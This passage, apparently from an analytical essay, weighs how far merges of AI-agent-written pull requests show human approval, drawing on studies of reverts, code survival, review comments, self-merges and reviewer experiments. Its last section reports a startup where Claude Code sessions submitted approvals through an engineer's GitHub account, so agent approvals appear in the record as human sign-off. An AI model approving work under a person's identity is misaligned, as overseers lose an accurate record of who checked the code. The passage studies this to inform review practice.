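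A revert undoes an earlier change, which is good evidence that someone no longer accepts that change. He et al. looked for reverts at a software company whose chief technology officer had asked engineers in June 2025 to use AI to double their merged PRs. They studied 196,212 PRs by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026, by which time the company labelled about 90% of new PRs as AI-authored. The merge rate fell from 91% to 85%, but the share of PRs that were reverts also declined slightly. In the two weeks after an AI-authored PR, developers were no more likely to follow it with a bug fix than with a new feature.

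Meanwhile, the share of PRs with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. The steady revert share could mean that the lost reviews hadn't been preventing much harm, or that people checked less before the merge and noticed fewer problems afterwards. He et al. treat it as evidence against a sudden drop in quality but warn that revert counts don't capture defects, incidents and maintainability problems. The growing volume of PRs also dilutes the share. Each developer's reverts rose to about 1.4 times their earlier number, while all PRs rose to 1.8 times.

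*Will It Survive?* (2026) reports that a study of public repositories by Kraishan found that no agent's code drew more follow-up changes than human code, although developers reverted Devin's PRs more often.

The absence of a revert is almost no evidence that anyone approved of a particular implementation choice. Suppose developers would revert the orders endpoint in one of every fifty cases where they didn't want its identifier format, and never where they did. The likelihood ratio for the absence of a revert is then 1/0.98, which raises the probability of approval from 0.70 to about 0.704. The true revert rate may be even lower than one in fifty, because reverting the whole endpoint is an excessive response to a format that a developer merely dislikes.

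### Survival of merged code

Survival studies measure how long individual lines of code stay unmodified, which could catch smaller disagreements than reverts do. Their results conflict. Popescu and colleagues found that human-written lines lasted longer than those of every agent they examined, over periods of up to three weeks. Xia and Miller followed lines in 182 repositories for up to a year and found no significant difference between human-written and agent-written lines in how soon somebody changed or removed them.

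Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, traced much of the conflict to measurement. They followed 854,139 lines from 2,802 merged PRs in 215 repositories and ran 88 versions of the analysis, varying choices such as how to track a line that moves and whether renaming a variable counts as a modification. Code from agents that a developer supervises, mostly Copilot, tended to last longer than human code whichever choices they made. For Devin, the result depended on whether they assumed that lines change independently. When they did, 15 of 22 analyses across repositories showed developers modifying Devin's code sooner than human code. When they allowed for lines in the same repository changing together, only three did.

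Knowing whether agent-written code lasts longer than human code would be little help in judging whether people approve of it, because code may remain only because nobody has revisited it. People also leave code alone when they don't understand it and are afraid of breaking something. If agents write more code that people don't revisit or are afraid to change, their code could last longer than human code even though fewer people approve of it.

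Later changes to agent-written code are just as ambiguous. Rahman, Begoug and Shihab describe a study by Sawada and colleagues in which developers most often changed agent-created files to extend a feature, and human-created files to fix a bug. A developer who extends code may be accepting it. If the shop's next developer moves the code for numeric identifiers into a shared function that both endpoints use, the original line is gone, but both endpoints now use the numeric format.

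Corrections are more informative than modifications in general, because somebody must have found a fault. Xia and Miller reported that agent-written lines were corrected at 1.49 times the rate of human-written lines. When Rahman, Begoug and Shihab repeated that design on their own data, the result depended on how they classified changes as corrections.

A better test of endorsement would count only cases where a person edited code right next to one of the agent's choices and could easily have changed that choice too. Even then, a developer fixing a date format may not think about the identifiers two lines above it.

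## Recorded human review in public repositories

Comments made before a merge are more direct evidence of scrutiny than how long the code lasts afterwards. Duma and colleagues counted comments on all 33,596 PRs in AIDev's curated subset, merged or not. They found no recorded review on 61.4% of the PRs, comments from AI agents alone on 22.7%, and human participation on 15.9%.

If the people behind that 15.9% had all examined the choice in question, and nobody else had, r would be 0.159. The likelihood ratio then couldn't exceed 1.19, and a merge could raise the probability of approval from 0.70 to about 0.74 at most. Anyone who read the code without commenting would push r higher, but they aren't included in a count of comments. Duma and colleagues class every PR without comments as unreviewed, but acknowledge that some may have been approved silently.

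### Comparison with human-written PRs

The 15.9% looks less remarkable given that, in repositories with both AI-generated and human-written PRs, people took part in nearly the same share of each.

| PRs | Number | No recorded review | Agents only | Human participation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-written, whole subset | 33,596 | 61.4% | 22.7% | 15.9% |
| Agent-written, shared repositories | 9,616 | 28.9% | 41.0% | 30.1% |
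| Human-written, shared repositories | 5,574 | 34.5% | 34.7% | 30.8% |

These percentages follow from the counts in the paper's tables. The text states that 40.34% of reviewed agent-written PRs have both human and agent comments, but the counts give 31.1%.

The shared repositories hold only 29% of the agent-written PRs, which is not enough to conclude that agents' PRs generally get the same attention as everyone else's. In the remaining repositories, the counts imply that people took part in 2,454 of 23,980 agent-written PRs, or about 10%.

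The figure for human-written PRs also depends heavily on what counts as review. In *On Autopilot?*, Gao, Banyongrakkul and colleagues (2026) collected human-written PRs from AIDev's repositories over the same period. Someone other than the creator had commented on or reviewed about 80% of the merged ones. Duma and colleagues report 31%, but for merged and unmerged PRs together. Part of the gap presumably comes from approvals without text, which GitHub allows and a count of comments misses. Gao and colleagues' sample is also about thirty times as large. The near-equality in the table may therefore hold for comments but not for review in general.

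### Steering and assessment

Human comments also differ between the two kinds of PR. Duma and colleagues sorted these comments using text patterns. A comment that pairs an agent's name with a command such as "fix" or "rebase" counts as steering, and a command to a test service counts as automation. Everything else is classed as human review, which includes detailed criticism but also "thanks" and "lgtm" (looks good to me). When they relabelled 800 comments by hand, they found that the patterns had classified 96.5% correctly.

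In the shared repositories, steering made up 25.9% of human comments on agent-written PRs and 1.6% of those on human-written ones. Excluding steering and automation, PRs with human participation averaged about 1.4 human comments when agent-written and 2.4 when human-written. People participated equally often in both kinds of PR, but they left roughly 40% fewer comments that could contain an assessment of the code on the agent-written ones.

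A comment that the patterns class as steering can still be good evidence of endorsement. If the shop's developer writes "@copilot update the endpoint to return identifiers as text", she has considered the format and rejected numbers. A comment of "lgtm" falls into the human review class but doesn't show that she considered the format. But she could also write "@copilot fix the failing test" without having opened any files. Sorting comments into broad classes doesn't show whether a comment mentions the identifiers, so one has to check that to know what it implies about them.

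### Who merges and who looks

Self-merges make up 77.5% of merged agent-written PRs and 57.6% of merged human-written ones. In the regression models of *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful*, having the same account open and close a PR multiplied the odds of a merge by about 5,419 for agent-written PRs and 219 for human-written ones. Both multipliers are probably inflated, because PRs that are still open count as unmerged and have no closing account to match.

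The paper warns that an agent might both write and merge a change, but most merged agent-written PRs were opened from people's accounts. Gao and colleagues count 19,263 of these, compared with 4,751 from bot accounts. If bots merged none of their own PRs, the 77.5% self-merge rate implies that about 97% of the merged PRs from people's accounts were merged by the same account that opened them.

Raida and Hou (2026), in *Early Adoption of Agentic Coding Tools by GitHub Projects*, reach a similar result by counting the people involved in each of 25,264 closed PRs by Copilot, Codex and Claude Code from May to July 2025. In 78.9% of the PRs, one person was both the only reviewer and the only human committer (though the paper's count of 19,488 is 77.1% of the total). In another 9.8%, one person reviewed and only the agent committed code.

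Raida and Hou describe the common pattern as one developer who reviews and modifies the agent's work. They count whoever merged or closed a PR among its participants, so a "reviewer" may have done nothing except click a button. Their data therefore don't show that this developer reads the code and fixes what needs fixing, as Help Net Security's *Small teams are the heaviest users of AI coding agents* claims. The broad definition would also explain why nearly nine in ten PRs in their data have a reviewer, while Duma and colleagues found human comments on only 16%.

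The term "committer" is also doubtful, because Raida and Hou recognise an agent's commits by words such as "codex" or "claude" in the author fields or the message. If an agent commits under the developer's name and leaves none of those words, they count its commit as the developer's. The 78.9% is therefore best understood as the share of PRs that involved only one person.

Some projects probably had nobody else to ask for a review. Projects with one to five contributors averaged 50.2 agent-written PRs over the three months, compared with 5.6 in medium-sized projects and 6.7 in large ones, because a few small projects used agents very heavily. Raida told Help Net Security that even small teams with more than 30 agent-written PRs mostly used a single reviewer.

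The merge rate was almost the same for PRs involving one person (81.2%) as for those involving several (80.3%). This doesn't show that a second reviewer has no effect, because the two groups of PRs differed: new features were the most common work for one person, and bug fixes for several. A second reviewer may also improve a change without rejecting it, which the merge rate doesn't measure.

### Is the invoker a reviewer or the author?

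In a sample of 2,860 repositories, Agarwal and colleagues found that 40.1% of agent-written PRs were examined only by whoever invoked the agent, while 21.5% of human-written PRs were examined only by their author.

The 40.1% had an independent review if the agent counts as the author, since the invoker was then reviewing work that was not her own. If the agent is a tool, like a compiler or autocomplete, the invoker is the author and reviewed her own work.

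Whether researchers count a merged PR as having outside human feedback often depends on which account opened it. Gao and colleagues measured the share of merged PRs with no feedback except from AI bots and the PR's creator. It was 1.7% for PRs opened by bot accounts and 79.0% for agent-written PRs opened by people's accounts. Part of the gap arises because, as with Pinna and colleagues' filter, a comment from the person who invoked the agent counts as outside feedback only if a bot opened the PR. Some of the gap probably reflects a real difference in review, but these figures can't show how much.

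Neither label quite fits the invoker. She didn't write the code, so she can notice mistakes in it as an outsider would, and she knows better than an outsider what she wanted. But she is likely to miss the same things in review that she missed in her request. The shop's developer, for example, didn't think to specify the identifier format in her prompt, so she will probably overlook it in the diff too. The colleague who maintains the mobile app would overlook different things. An invoker's check is therefore decent evidence about the behaviour she asked for and weaker evidence about the choices she left open, which a later agent has to guess at.

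### Merges without outside feedback

Gao and colleagues also grouped contributors by how much they had written of the code as it stood just before the repository's first agent-written PR. "Owners" had written at least some of it. The table covers only merged PRs.

| Who opened the PR | Merged PRs | No outside human feedback | Mean time to merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bot account | 4,751 | 1.7% | 2.42 days |
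| Person with an agent, top half of owners | 4,953 | 60.7% | 1.03 days |
| Person with an agent, lower half of owners | 692 | 57.5% | 0.62 days |
| Person with an agent, non-owner | 13,618 | 86.8% | 0.18 days |
| Person without an agent, top half of owners | 54,261 | 14.7% | 2.32 days |
| Person without an agent, lower half of owners | 5,385 | 23.0% | 1.82 days |
| Person without an agent, non-owner | 80,396 | 23.0% | 3.68 days |

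The paper's summary says approximately 80% of non-owners' merges had no explicit review. The paper's counts give 86.8% for non-owners, and the rate for all three groups of people who used an agent combined is 79.0%.

The self-merge rates suggest that most of these "non-owners" were people the project already trusted, rather than strangers whose AI-written code maintainers merged with little scrutiny. If about 97% of the merges from people's accounts were self-merges, most of these 13,618 were too, and merging a PR requires write access to the repository. Even if the bots had merged all their own PRs, which is implausible, at least 60% of the non-owners' merges would still be self-merges. These people may have joined recently, or Git may have listed their earlier work under another name, since Gao and colleagues didn't reconcile people's different usernames.

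The merge rates fit this explanation. Among people working without an agent, non-owners had the lowest merge rate, at 78.4% compared with 89.7% for the top half of owners. With an agent, non-owners had the highest rate, at 84.8% compared with about 73% for owners. Maintainers seem unlikely to prefer non-owners' code only when an agent wrote it.

Self-merging also accounts for some of the speed, because someone who merges her own PR doesn't have to wait for a colleague to be free. The non-owners' mean was 0.18 days, or a little over four hours. Agarwal and colleagues likewise found that developers merged agents' PRs several times faster than human-written ones. The shorter wait may or may not mean that developers spent less time reading the agents' PRs.

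*The Quiet Contributions* (Hasan, Rabbi and Zibran, 2026) looked only at silent PRs, those with no comments or discussion. Of 7,191 agent-written PRs to popular Python repositories, 5,015 (69.8%) were silent. Codex wrote 4,557 of the 4,762 that had closed, and developers merged 95.7% of those. The merge rate is high partly because people who object to a PR usually say why, which removes it from the silent group.

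Because the silent PRs had no comments to examine, Hasan and colleagues compared the code before and after each PR using static analysis, which inspects code without running it. Of these PRs, 36.9% made the code more complex and 3.2% made it simpler. They conclude that merged and rejected PRs look too similar in complexity, quality and security for these factors to explain the decisions.

For Codex, that conclusion seems too strong. Quality warnings increased in 46.6% of its rejected silent PRs and in 29.8% of the merged ones. With nearly 200 rejected PRs, a gap of that size is unlikely to be due to chance. Somebody may have read the code and said nothing, or an automatic style check may have failed and the developer may have closed the PR without reading the code. A silent decision to merge or reject is some evidence about the code, but it doesn't show that a person examined it.

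### Feedback and edits before the merge

Peralta and colleagues avoided some of the problems of automatic counting by inspecting their 364 merged PRs by hand. In 56 (15.4%), the agent revised its code after feedback or a reviewer added commits. In 288 (79.1%), neither happened, and the remaining 20 were unclear.

Nearly all the visible involvement was in PRs from Copilot (29 of 49) and Devin (25 of 107). It appeared in only one of 167 Codex PRs, one of 33 Cursor PRs and none of the eight Claude Code PRs. The overall rate of 15.4% therefore describes none of the agents well, and it would change with the mix of agents in the sample.

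Peralta and colleagues link these differences to the repositories, some of which have stricter automatic checks or routinely use several rounds of review. Where people talk to the agent probably matters too. A Copilot user can ask for a revision by commenting on the PR, while a Cursor user can ask in the editor and open the PR once she is satisfied. Even if she had asked for three revisions of the orders endpoint in the editor, the PR would still count as merged without a feedback loop.

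Peralta and colleagues describe the PRs in their sample as human-reviewed, but their filter removed only those where bots had done all the reviewing. Some of the rejected PRs they inspected had no comments. The 79.1% may therefore include PRs that nobody discussed as well as those that someone discussed and accepted without changes.

### Longer conversations about agents' code

Some evidence suggests that people put more effort into reviewing agents' code than other people's. Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, analysed 278,790 conversations attached to specific lines of code in 300 projects. Conversations started by a person averaged 1.76 comments on human-written code and 11.8% more on agent-written code.

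This count includes the agent's replies. The percentages imply an average of about 1.97 comments per conversation on agent-written code, and an agent joined in about two thirds of those conversations, so people wrote at most about 1.3 comments per conversation. On human-written code, people wrote nearly all of the average 1.76 comments, but some of those were the author's replies to the reviewer. The extra length could mean that agents answer more often than human authors do. Some of it also comes from friction, as in a 16-turn exchange in Agoric/agoric-sdk where a reviewer asked where a promised follow-up PR was and the agent replied that it couldn't create PRs.

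Human comments on agent-written code seem to lead to changes about as often as comments on human-written code. In the same paper, 17.5% of conversations about agent-written code ended with a related change after the first round of human comments, compared with 47.6% for human-written code. But the lower figure counts all conversations about agents' code, and 66.4% of them hadn't ended at that point. Among those that had, about 52% led to a change.

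The questions reviewers ask are more relevant to implementation choices. Requests for clarification or reasons made up 31% of their opening comments on human-written code and 17% on agent-written code. Comments that proposed a change without asking a question or naming a weakness made up 11.7% on human-written code and 32.6% on agent-written code. This fits the steering that Duma and colleagues found. Asking a colleague "why numbers?" starts a discussion of the choice, and reviewers seem to ask agents such questions about half as often.

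The study covers only review conversations, so it provides no evidence about PRs merged without comment. Only 6,519 of the conversations (2.3%) were human reviews of agent-written code. Zhong and colleagues also identify a PR's author by the account, so they count PRs that Codex, Cursor or Claude Code wrote under a developer's name as human-written. Their results therefore apply mainly to agents with their own accounts, such as Copilot.

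### Changes since mid-2025

The AIDev figures above describe PRs from before August 2025, when many developers were trying these agents for the first time. Agarwal and colleagues followed the same repositories until February 2026. The share of merged agent-written PRs with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 towards about 14%, the steady rate for human-written PRs. They calculated the share for each project before averaging, so a few projects with thousands of PRs couldn't dominate the result.

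This is the best evidence that unreviewed merging was partly temporary. It isn't clear how much of the new review is independent, because threads in which the author is the only human participant appear to count as reviewed. The mix of agents and projects also changed over those months. If developers moved from directing agents privately to directing them on GitHub, recorded review would rise even if nobody read more code.

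Other evidence points the opposite way. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the share of PRs with any human review fell as AI use spread, and the reviewers Yu and colleagues followed commented less as they gained experience. These findings are compatible if more PRs now get a review but each review is shallower. In an invented example, if the share of PRs that someone reviews rises from 50% to 86% while the share of choices a reviewer considers falls from 30% to 15%, the average r falls slightly, from 0.15 to 0.13.

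### Telling a rubber stamp from a silent reading

Two merges of a 600-line PR without comments look the same on GitHub, even if one developer read every line in her editor before the agent opened the PR and the other only clicked the button. None of the signs that might distinguish these cases is fully reliable.

Reading speed is the easiest measure to calculate. Dividing the lines changed by the minutes between the last push and the merge gives the slowest pace at which someone could have read the final version in that time. Six hundred lines in four minutes is 150 lines a minute, too fast for careful reading. But the calculation assumes that the reading began after the last push. The wavesurfer.js owner who merged a faulty cache after four minutes may have spent half an hour reading the code beforehand. Automatically generated files also inflate the line count. A slow pace is even weaker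 evidence, since the PR may have sat unopened over a weekend.

A request for changes shows that the reviewer was willing to delay the merge over a problem. In the model, this is evidence that d is above zero for that kind of problem. It doesn't show that she read the rest of the PR, and a failed test or a review agent's comment may have prompted the request. If she asks for a missing test and then merges, her view of the identifiers remains unknown. The absence of a request is also ambiguous, because she may have had no objections or may have resolved them with the agent in private.

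Review comments sometimes concern implementation choices. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) cite Haider and Zimmermann's analysis of 19,450 comments on specific lines in 3,177 agent-written PRs. The comments were often about refactoring, documentation and code style, though some of these presumably came from review agents. Rahman, Alam and colleagues also caution that such records give limited insight into criteria that reviewers never express.

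The number of comments is a poor measure of how closely someone read a PR. In the regression models of *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful*, each additional reviewer comment was associated with 2.7% higher odds of a merge for human-written PRs and 2.8% lower odds for agent-written ones. A long thread on an agent's PR may mean that the work needed a lot of correction. Watanabe, Tsuchida and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Coding Agents Communicate*, found that agents write PR descriptions in different styles, and that these styles are associated with how much reviewers engage and how quickly they respond. A reviewer might leave fewer comments because a clear description answered her questions, or because it convinced her that she didn't need to open the diff.

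An edit by the reviewer is the strongest of these signs, since she has almost certainly seen the lines she changed and may have seen the ones around them. Peralta and colleagues describe a Copilot PR in the repository primer/view_components to which a reviewer added corrective commits before merging it. Such an edit is weak evidence that the reviewer read other files, and a developer can also have an agent make the correction and commit it under her name. If there are no edits, the reviewer may have found the code fine or may not have looked at it.

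Combining the signs works better for ruling out that someone read the code than for establishing it. If a scheduled automation started the agent, the person who merged had no earlier contact with the code, and the merge came one minute after a push of 2,000 new lines, it is safe to say that nobody read them all. No combination of speed, requests and comment counts can show with the same confidence that someone considered whether the identifiers should be numbers. That would require a recorded comment on the identifiers or an edit to them.

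## Experiments with people who judge patches

Experiments avoid part of this difficulty, because researchers can ask someone to review the code and control what that person sees. In March 2026 METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, published a study in which four active maintainers of open-source projects judged 296 AI-written patches (sets of code changes) as if deciding whether to merge them. Two of the maintainers were from scikit-learn, one was from Sphinx and one was from pytest.

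The patches were attempts at SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues from open-source repositories, in which an automated grader runs tests on each attempt. METR used the 95 issues from the three projects, with patches by five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet (mid-2024) to Claude Sonnet 4.5 (late 2025). It uploaded the patches to private copies of the repositories, restored to their historical state, so that the maintainers could review them on GitHub much as they normally do.

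METR didn't tell the maintainers who or what had written each patch. The maintainers either accepted the patch or requested changes, gave a main reason for any request, and estimated how close the patch was to being mergeable, from 0 to 100%. The usual automated checks wouldn't run on the old code, so METR told the maintainers that the patches had passed a grader built from tests. It also asked them to ignore missing tests. This favoured the agents, because they hadn't been prompted to write proper tests.

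The counts by model add up to 265 AI patches that had passed the grader. The other 31 seem to be patches that had failed it, which maintainers reviewed as a check on the grader. The maintainers found that the grader had rejected valid work on only one of 27 issues.

### Reasons for requesting changes

METR concludes that maintainers wouldn't merge about half of the AI patches that passed the tests. The published rates imply that maintainers accepted a little under 40% of these patches as submitted. However, they accepted only 68% of the human-written patches included as a control. METR reports the AI results as a percentage of that baseline, which puts the AI patches at roughly 55%.

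Maintainers could give three reasons for requesting changes: the patch didn't properly fix the issue, it broke other code, or its quality was poor, for example because it was verbose or ignored the repository's standards. The mix of reasons varied by model. Maintainers accepted Claude Opus 4's patches barely more often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, but more of Opus 4's failures were due to code quality alone, while more of Sonnet's were due to failed tests. GPT-5 did substantially worse on code quality than Anthropic's models.

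The patch fixes the issue and passes the tests, so an objection to its code quality is mostly an objection to implementation choices. People who have to examine patches evidently reject some over such choices, so d can be well above zero for them.

Developers on GitHub merged about 65% of the agent-written bug fixes in AIDev's curated subset, a far larger share than METR's maintainers accepted. Unread code isn't the only possible explanation for the difference. METR's agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a developer who invokes an agent can ask for revisions or discard a bad attempt before opening a PR. METR says that better prompting could probably resolve many of the quality problems, and it doesn't claim that the agents are incapable of passing review.

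Strictness also varied a lot between projects. After adjustment for the human baseline, the grader's pass rate exceeded the maintainers' by 18 percentage points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. One person judged all the Sphinx patches and another all the pytest patches, so the differences could come from the projects or from the individual reviewers.

### Patches that projects had already merged

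The control result is more relevant to what a merge means than the headline result. The 47 human-written patches were the actual fixes the projects had merged, and the maintainers accepted about 32 of them (68%). With so few patches, a standard 95% interval runs from about 54% to 80%. Even at 80%, maintainers would send back one in five patches that the projects had merged.

Some of this instability may come from the experiment. The issues were old, and standards may have changed since. The maintainers had no automated checks, and requesting changes in a hypothetical review doesn't delay work that anyone is waiting for. In a real project, many of these requests would lead to a small revision and then a merge. However, a maintainer might recognise a patch from their own project, which would raise the 68%. METR split the scikit-learn patches between two maintainers instead of giving both the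 same ones, so the results don't show how often two people disagree about a patch today.

The disagreements seem to have been mostly about details. On average, the maintainers rated the human patches 90% of the way to mergeable, and they rated about 85% of the patches at 80% or higher. If a patch contains ten choices and a maintainer has just a 4% independent chance of objecting to each, she'll accept only 66% of patches. A typical choice in merged human code may therefore be much safer to copy than the 68% suggests, although maintainers presumably also accepted some patches with choices they disliked.

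We can't turn the 68% into a likelihood ratio, because METR included no human-written patches that the projects had rejected. If the maintainers would have accepted 68% of those too, the original merges would be no evidence of the maintainers' views. The control does show that maintainers can disagree about a patch even after it has been properly reviewed and merged, whoever wrote it.

### Not looking and not noticing

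METR's maintainers had to record a judgement of every patch, which nobody requires of a developer who clicks the merge button. In ordinary work, an unwanted choice can get through because the reviewer doesn't look at it, or because she looks and doesn't notice anything wrong. Not looking lowers r in the likelihood-ratio model, and not noticing lowers d. (Noticing the problem and letting it pass also lowers d.)

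The strength of a merge as evidence depends only on the product rd, where r is the probability that the reviewer examined the choice and d is the probability that a reviewer who examines it catches a problem. If r is 0.25 and d is 0.8, the likelihood ratio is 1.25, and swapping the two values doesn't change it. If we learn that the reviewer did examine the choice, r becomes 1 and the ratio becomes 1/(1 − d). With d at 0.8, the ratio is 5 and a prior of 0.70 rises to 0.92. With d at 0.25, the ratio is 1.33 and the prior rises only to 0.76. Proof that someone read the code is therefore much weaker evidence if readers usually miss the kind of problem in question.

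Data from real projects rarely show whether reviewers didn't read something or read it and missed the problem. In 17 of 28 merged performance fixes that *Merged, Not Measured* checked, the accompanying tests also pass on the code without the fix, so passing them doesn't show that the fix works. The maintainers may never have opened the tests, or they may have read them without realising this.

Problems in a patch may be hard to notice even for someone who looks for them. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) followed 6,774 merged agent-written PRs and found that their odds of needing a later fix were 1.62 times those of human-written PRs in the same repositories. Yet the signals measured at merge time were nearly the same for PRs that later needed a fix as for the rest.

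Two research teams happened upon participants who seemed not to be looking at the code. In *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases*, Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026) asked 447 Microsoft engineers to review code and initially made comments optional. Some participants left none, even on code with planted bugs, so the researchers began to require at least one. In *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review*, Gao, Muñoz Barón and colleagues (2026) suspected shallow reviewing when some people finished a pilot very quickly, so they made everyone write a reason for each decision. Requirements like these probably make r higher in an experiment than in a repository where one click is enough.

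### How much a willing reviewer finds

*Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) reports a controlled experiment that gives a rough idea of what people catch when they do review code. The researchers planted 48 problems in 12 small programs and analysed 72 reviews by 29 people with professional experience. Most of the problems concerned maintainability, such as duplicated code or comments that contradicted the code, and the rest were bugs.

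In 24 of the reviews, the reviewer had no help. In another 24, they started from a review that ChatGPT generated, and in the last 24, they started from one that listed every planted problem. The researchers wrote this complete review themselves but presented it as automatically generated.

Reviewers without help found a median of 50% of the planted problems. Those who started from ChatGPT's review also found a median of 50%, although it had already pointed out 42% on average. Across both groups, reviewers found all the planted problems in only 12 of 48 reviews.

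If we use 50% as an estimate of rd, the likelihood ratio is 2, and a merge raises a prior of 0.70 to 0.82. That estimate is probably too high for implementation choices. Tufano and colleagues chose problems that a competent outsider could recognise, whereas numeric identifiers are wrong only if the team wants text, which an outsider can't know. A reviewer might also report a problem but still allow the merge. Because nobody recorded which lines the participants had read, the half of the problems they didn't report includes both kinds of failure.

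### Reviewing with an AI review alongside

The ChatGPT review did change where people looked. Each reviewer commented on about as many lines with it as without it, but different reviewers converged on the same lines. Together, they commented on 484 distinct lines without help and 371 when they started from ChatGPT's review. They kept 89% of its comments on average. An AI review therefore seems to raise r for the lines it mentions and may lower it for the others. If the review comments on the shop's identifiers, the developer will probably think about them, but if it comments only on error handling, she may be less likely to think about the identifiers than if she had no AI review.

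Tufano and colleagues found no significant effect on reviewers' time or confidence. Reviews took a mean of 42 minutes without help, 56 with ChatGPT's review and 57 with the complete review. The researchers warn that their sample may have been too small to detect real differences. By contrast, *Intuition to Evidence* (2025) cites an experiment with over 200 engineers in which an AI assistant cut average review time by 23%. The engineers may have read more efficiently, or they may have read less.

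The default display also affects how much people check. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) describes a randomised trial in which reviewers saw patches that an AI had generated from their comments. They spent 5.5% longer looking at the change, and engineers said they felt they had to check the AI's patch as well. The extra time disappeared when the team collapsed the patches in the reviewers' view. Reviewers could still open them, but presumably fewer did.

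Gao, Muñoz Barón and colleagues tested how an AI system's explanations affect people's decisions to accept or reject PRs. They showed 34 people, about half of them working developers, nine small PRs with the system's recommendations. Participants followed the recommendation 67% of the time when it came without reasons, 89% when the system listed its reasons, and 77% when it also linked those reasons to particular lines. Only the difference between 67% and 89% was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and a mistake in the random assignment may have contributed to it.

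A list of reasons changed people's decisions without significantly changing the time they spent per PR, which was around two and a half minutes in each condition. Every recommendation matched the project's actual decision, so following the advice gave the right answer even if people were simply deferring to it. The experiment therefore can't show what people do with bad advice. Rahman, Alam and colleagues list automation bias (accepting a machine's output without enough checking) and fatigue among the effects on reviewers of AI-written PRs that need controlled studies.

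### Code that carries an AI label

In the survey reported in *Plausible Is Not Enough*, 64.9% of respondents said they initially trust AI-written PRs less than human-written ones, and 10.9% said they trust them more. If developers act on this distrust, r should be higher for code that they know an agent wrote.

The Microsoft experiment found no sign that reviewers penalized authors for disclosing AI assistance. Each engineer reviewed the same four pieces of code, and the researchers randomly varied whether the commit message disclosed AI assistance and whether the author was an entry-level or a principal engineer. Disclosure changed ratings of the author's competence by −0.03 standard deviations (95% interval −0.13 to 0.06) and had no detectable effect on the number of comments. Butler and colleagues report that Gai and colleagues had found a penalty at a Chinese technology company, but the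 Microsoft interval rules out one that large. The penalty at the Chinese company came from reviewers who hadn't adopted AI themselves, while 97.8% of the Microsoft participants used it to write code.

The author's job title did matter, as engineers rated identical code 0.15 standard deviations higher when it supposedly came from a principal engineer. It is less clear how many noticed the AI disclosure, which was one sentence in the commit message. Among reviews with written feedback, 28 of 238 mentioned AI when the message disclosed it and 7 of 236 when it didn't. The disclosure also named a person as the author and AI as an aid, so the result may not apply to a PR that a bot opened. Butler and colleagues measured ratings and comments, not how many of the planted bugs the engineers found.

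A more conspicuous label did hold people's attention for longer. Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, tracked the eyes of 32 practitioners who each reviewed four Python files. People had written all the code, but the researchers highlighted some passages and labelled them as the output of a fictional AI tool. Different participants saw the same passages with and without the label. The label made little difference for short, simple passages, but people spent about 15 seconds (60%) longer on a 25-line passage when it was labelled.

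The length of the jumps participants' eyes made between resting points didn't change (estimated effect 0.01, 95% interval −0.07 to 0.10). Khojah and colleagues treat short jumps as a sign of detailed reading, so they conclude that participants spent more time on labelled code without reading it more thoroughly. Participants weren't good judges of how thoroughly they read. Many said they had been more thorough with labelled code, while 20 of the 32 said their approach and criteria hadn't changed.

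The label can also change what counts as suspicious. One game developer said that if a person writes strangely complex code, there is probably a reason for it, but the same code from an AI system just looks strange. This would raise d for odd choices, but not for numeric identifiers, which look ordinary.

Each label included the prompt that had supposedly produced the code, and 14 participants used the prompt in their review. Seven of them at least sometimes treated it as a requirement and checked the code against it. This check can reveal where the code departs from the request, but it does not help reviewers judge choices the request left open, such as the format of the shop's identifiers.

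Khojah and colleagues also planted faults in the files, but they told participants their performance wouldn't be assessed, and they didn't count how many faults each person found. An experiment that counted them would separate the two failures directly, because the eye tracker would show whether someone who missed a fault had looked at the line.

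## Who made the decision behind a recorded approval

In the experiments, the researchers knew that a person had made each judgement. On GitHub, an approval from a developer's account may come from an agent using her login. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) describes a company where agents routinely submitted approvals this way, and where nobody can now tell which of those approvals a person decided on.

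The company is Bashi AI, a London startup whose software helps credit funds analyse borrowers' financial documents. Manji is the technical lead of its three-person engineering team. In autumn 2026 the company was preparing for a SOC 2 audit, an outside check of how a firm protects its clients' data. Bashi AI chose to offer approval of each change by someone other than its author as evidence that it controls what goes into its product, though SOC 2 doesn't require a second reviewer.

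Manji ran many Claude Code sessions in parallel. Some wrote code, one reviewed the engineers' PRs and submitted approvals, and another ran the merges. No agent had its own GitHub account. Manji's sessions used his account, and the engineers' sessions used theirs.

### Matching approvals to agent sessions

Manji studied all 786 PRs merged between 21 July and 16 October 2026. He classed 657 (84%) as associated with agents. Of these, 229 carried an explicit marker, such as a line naming the agent as co-author, and the other 428 came from his own account, where agent sessions opened nearly all the PRs. He searched the saved transcripts of his sessions for commands that approved or merged a PR, and matched each command to the event that followed on GitHub. The transcripts went back to 14 September. When he checked 15 approvals and 15 merges by hand, he found one wrong match.

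From 3 October to the end of the study, the main branch received 263 merges, not counting automatic updates of outside software packages. All 263 had a valid approval from an account other than the author's and a passing test run on the exact revision merged. Some merges before that date or into other branches lacked one or both.

| Account that gave the valid approval | Account that opened the PR | Merges |
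|---|---|---|
| An engineer's | Manji's | 185 |
| An engineer's | The other engineer's | 7 |
| Manji's only, submitted by an agent session | An engineer's, with agent markers | 57 |
| Manji's only, submitted by an agent session | An engineer's, without agent markers | 14 |

The last two rows add up to 71 merges, or 27%, that relied only on an approval an agent session had submitted through Manji's account. From 28 September, when the team began working under the approval rule, his account approved 86 PRs other than the automatic updates, and an agent session submitted every one of those approvals.

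In the 57 merges with agent markers, one agent had worked on the code and another had submitted the approval. GitHub's record of these merges looks like one colleague approving another's work.

### Relayed and delegated decisions

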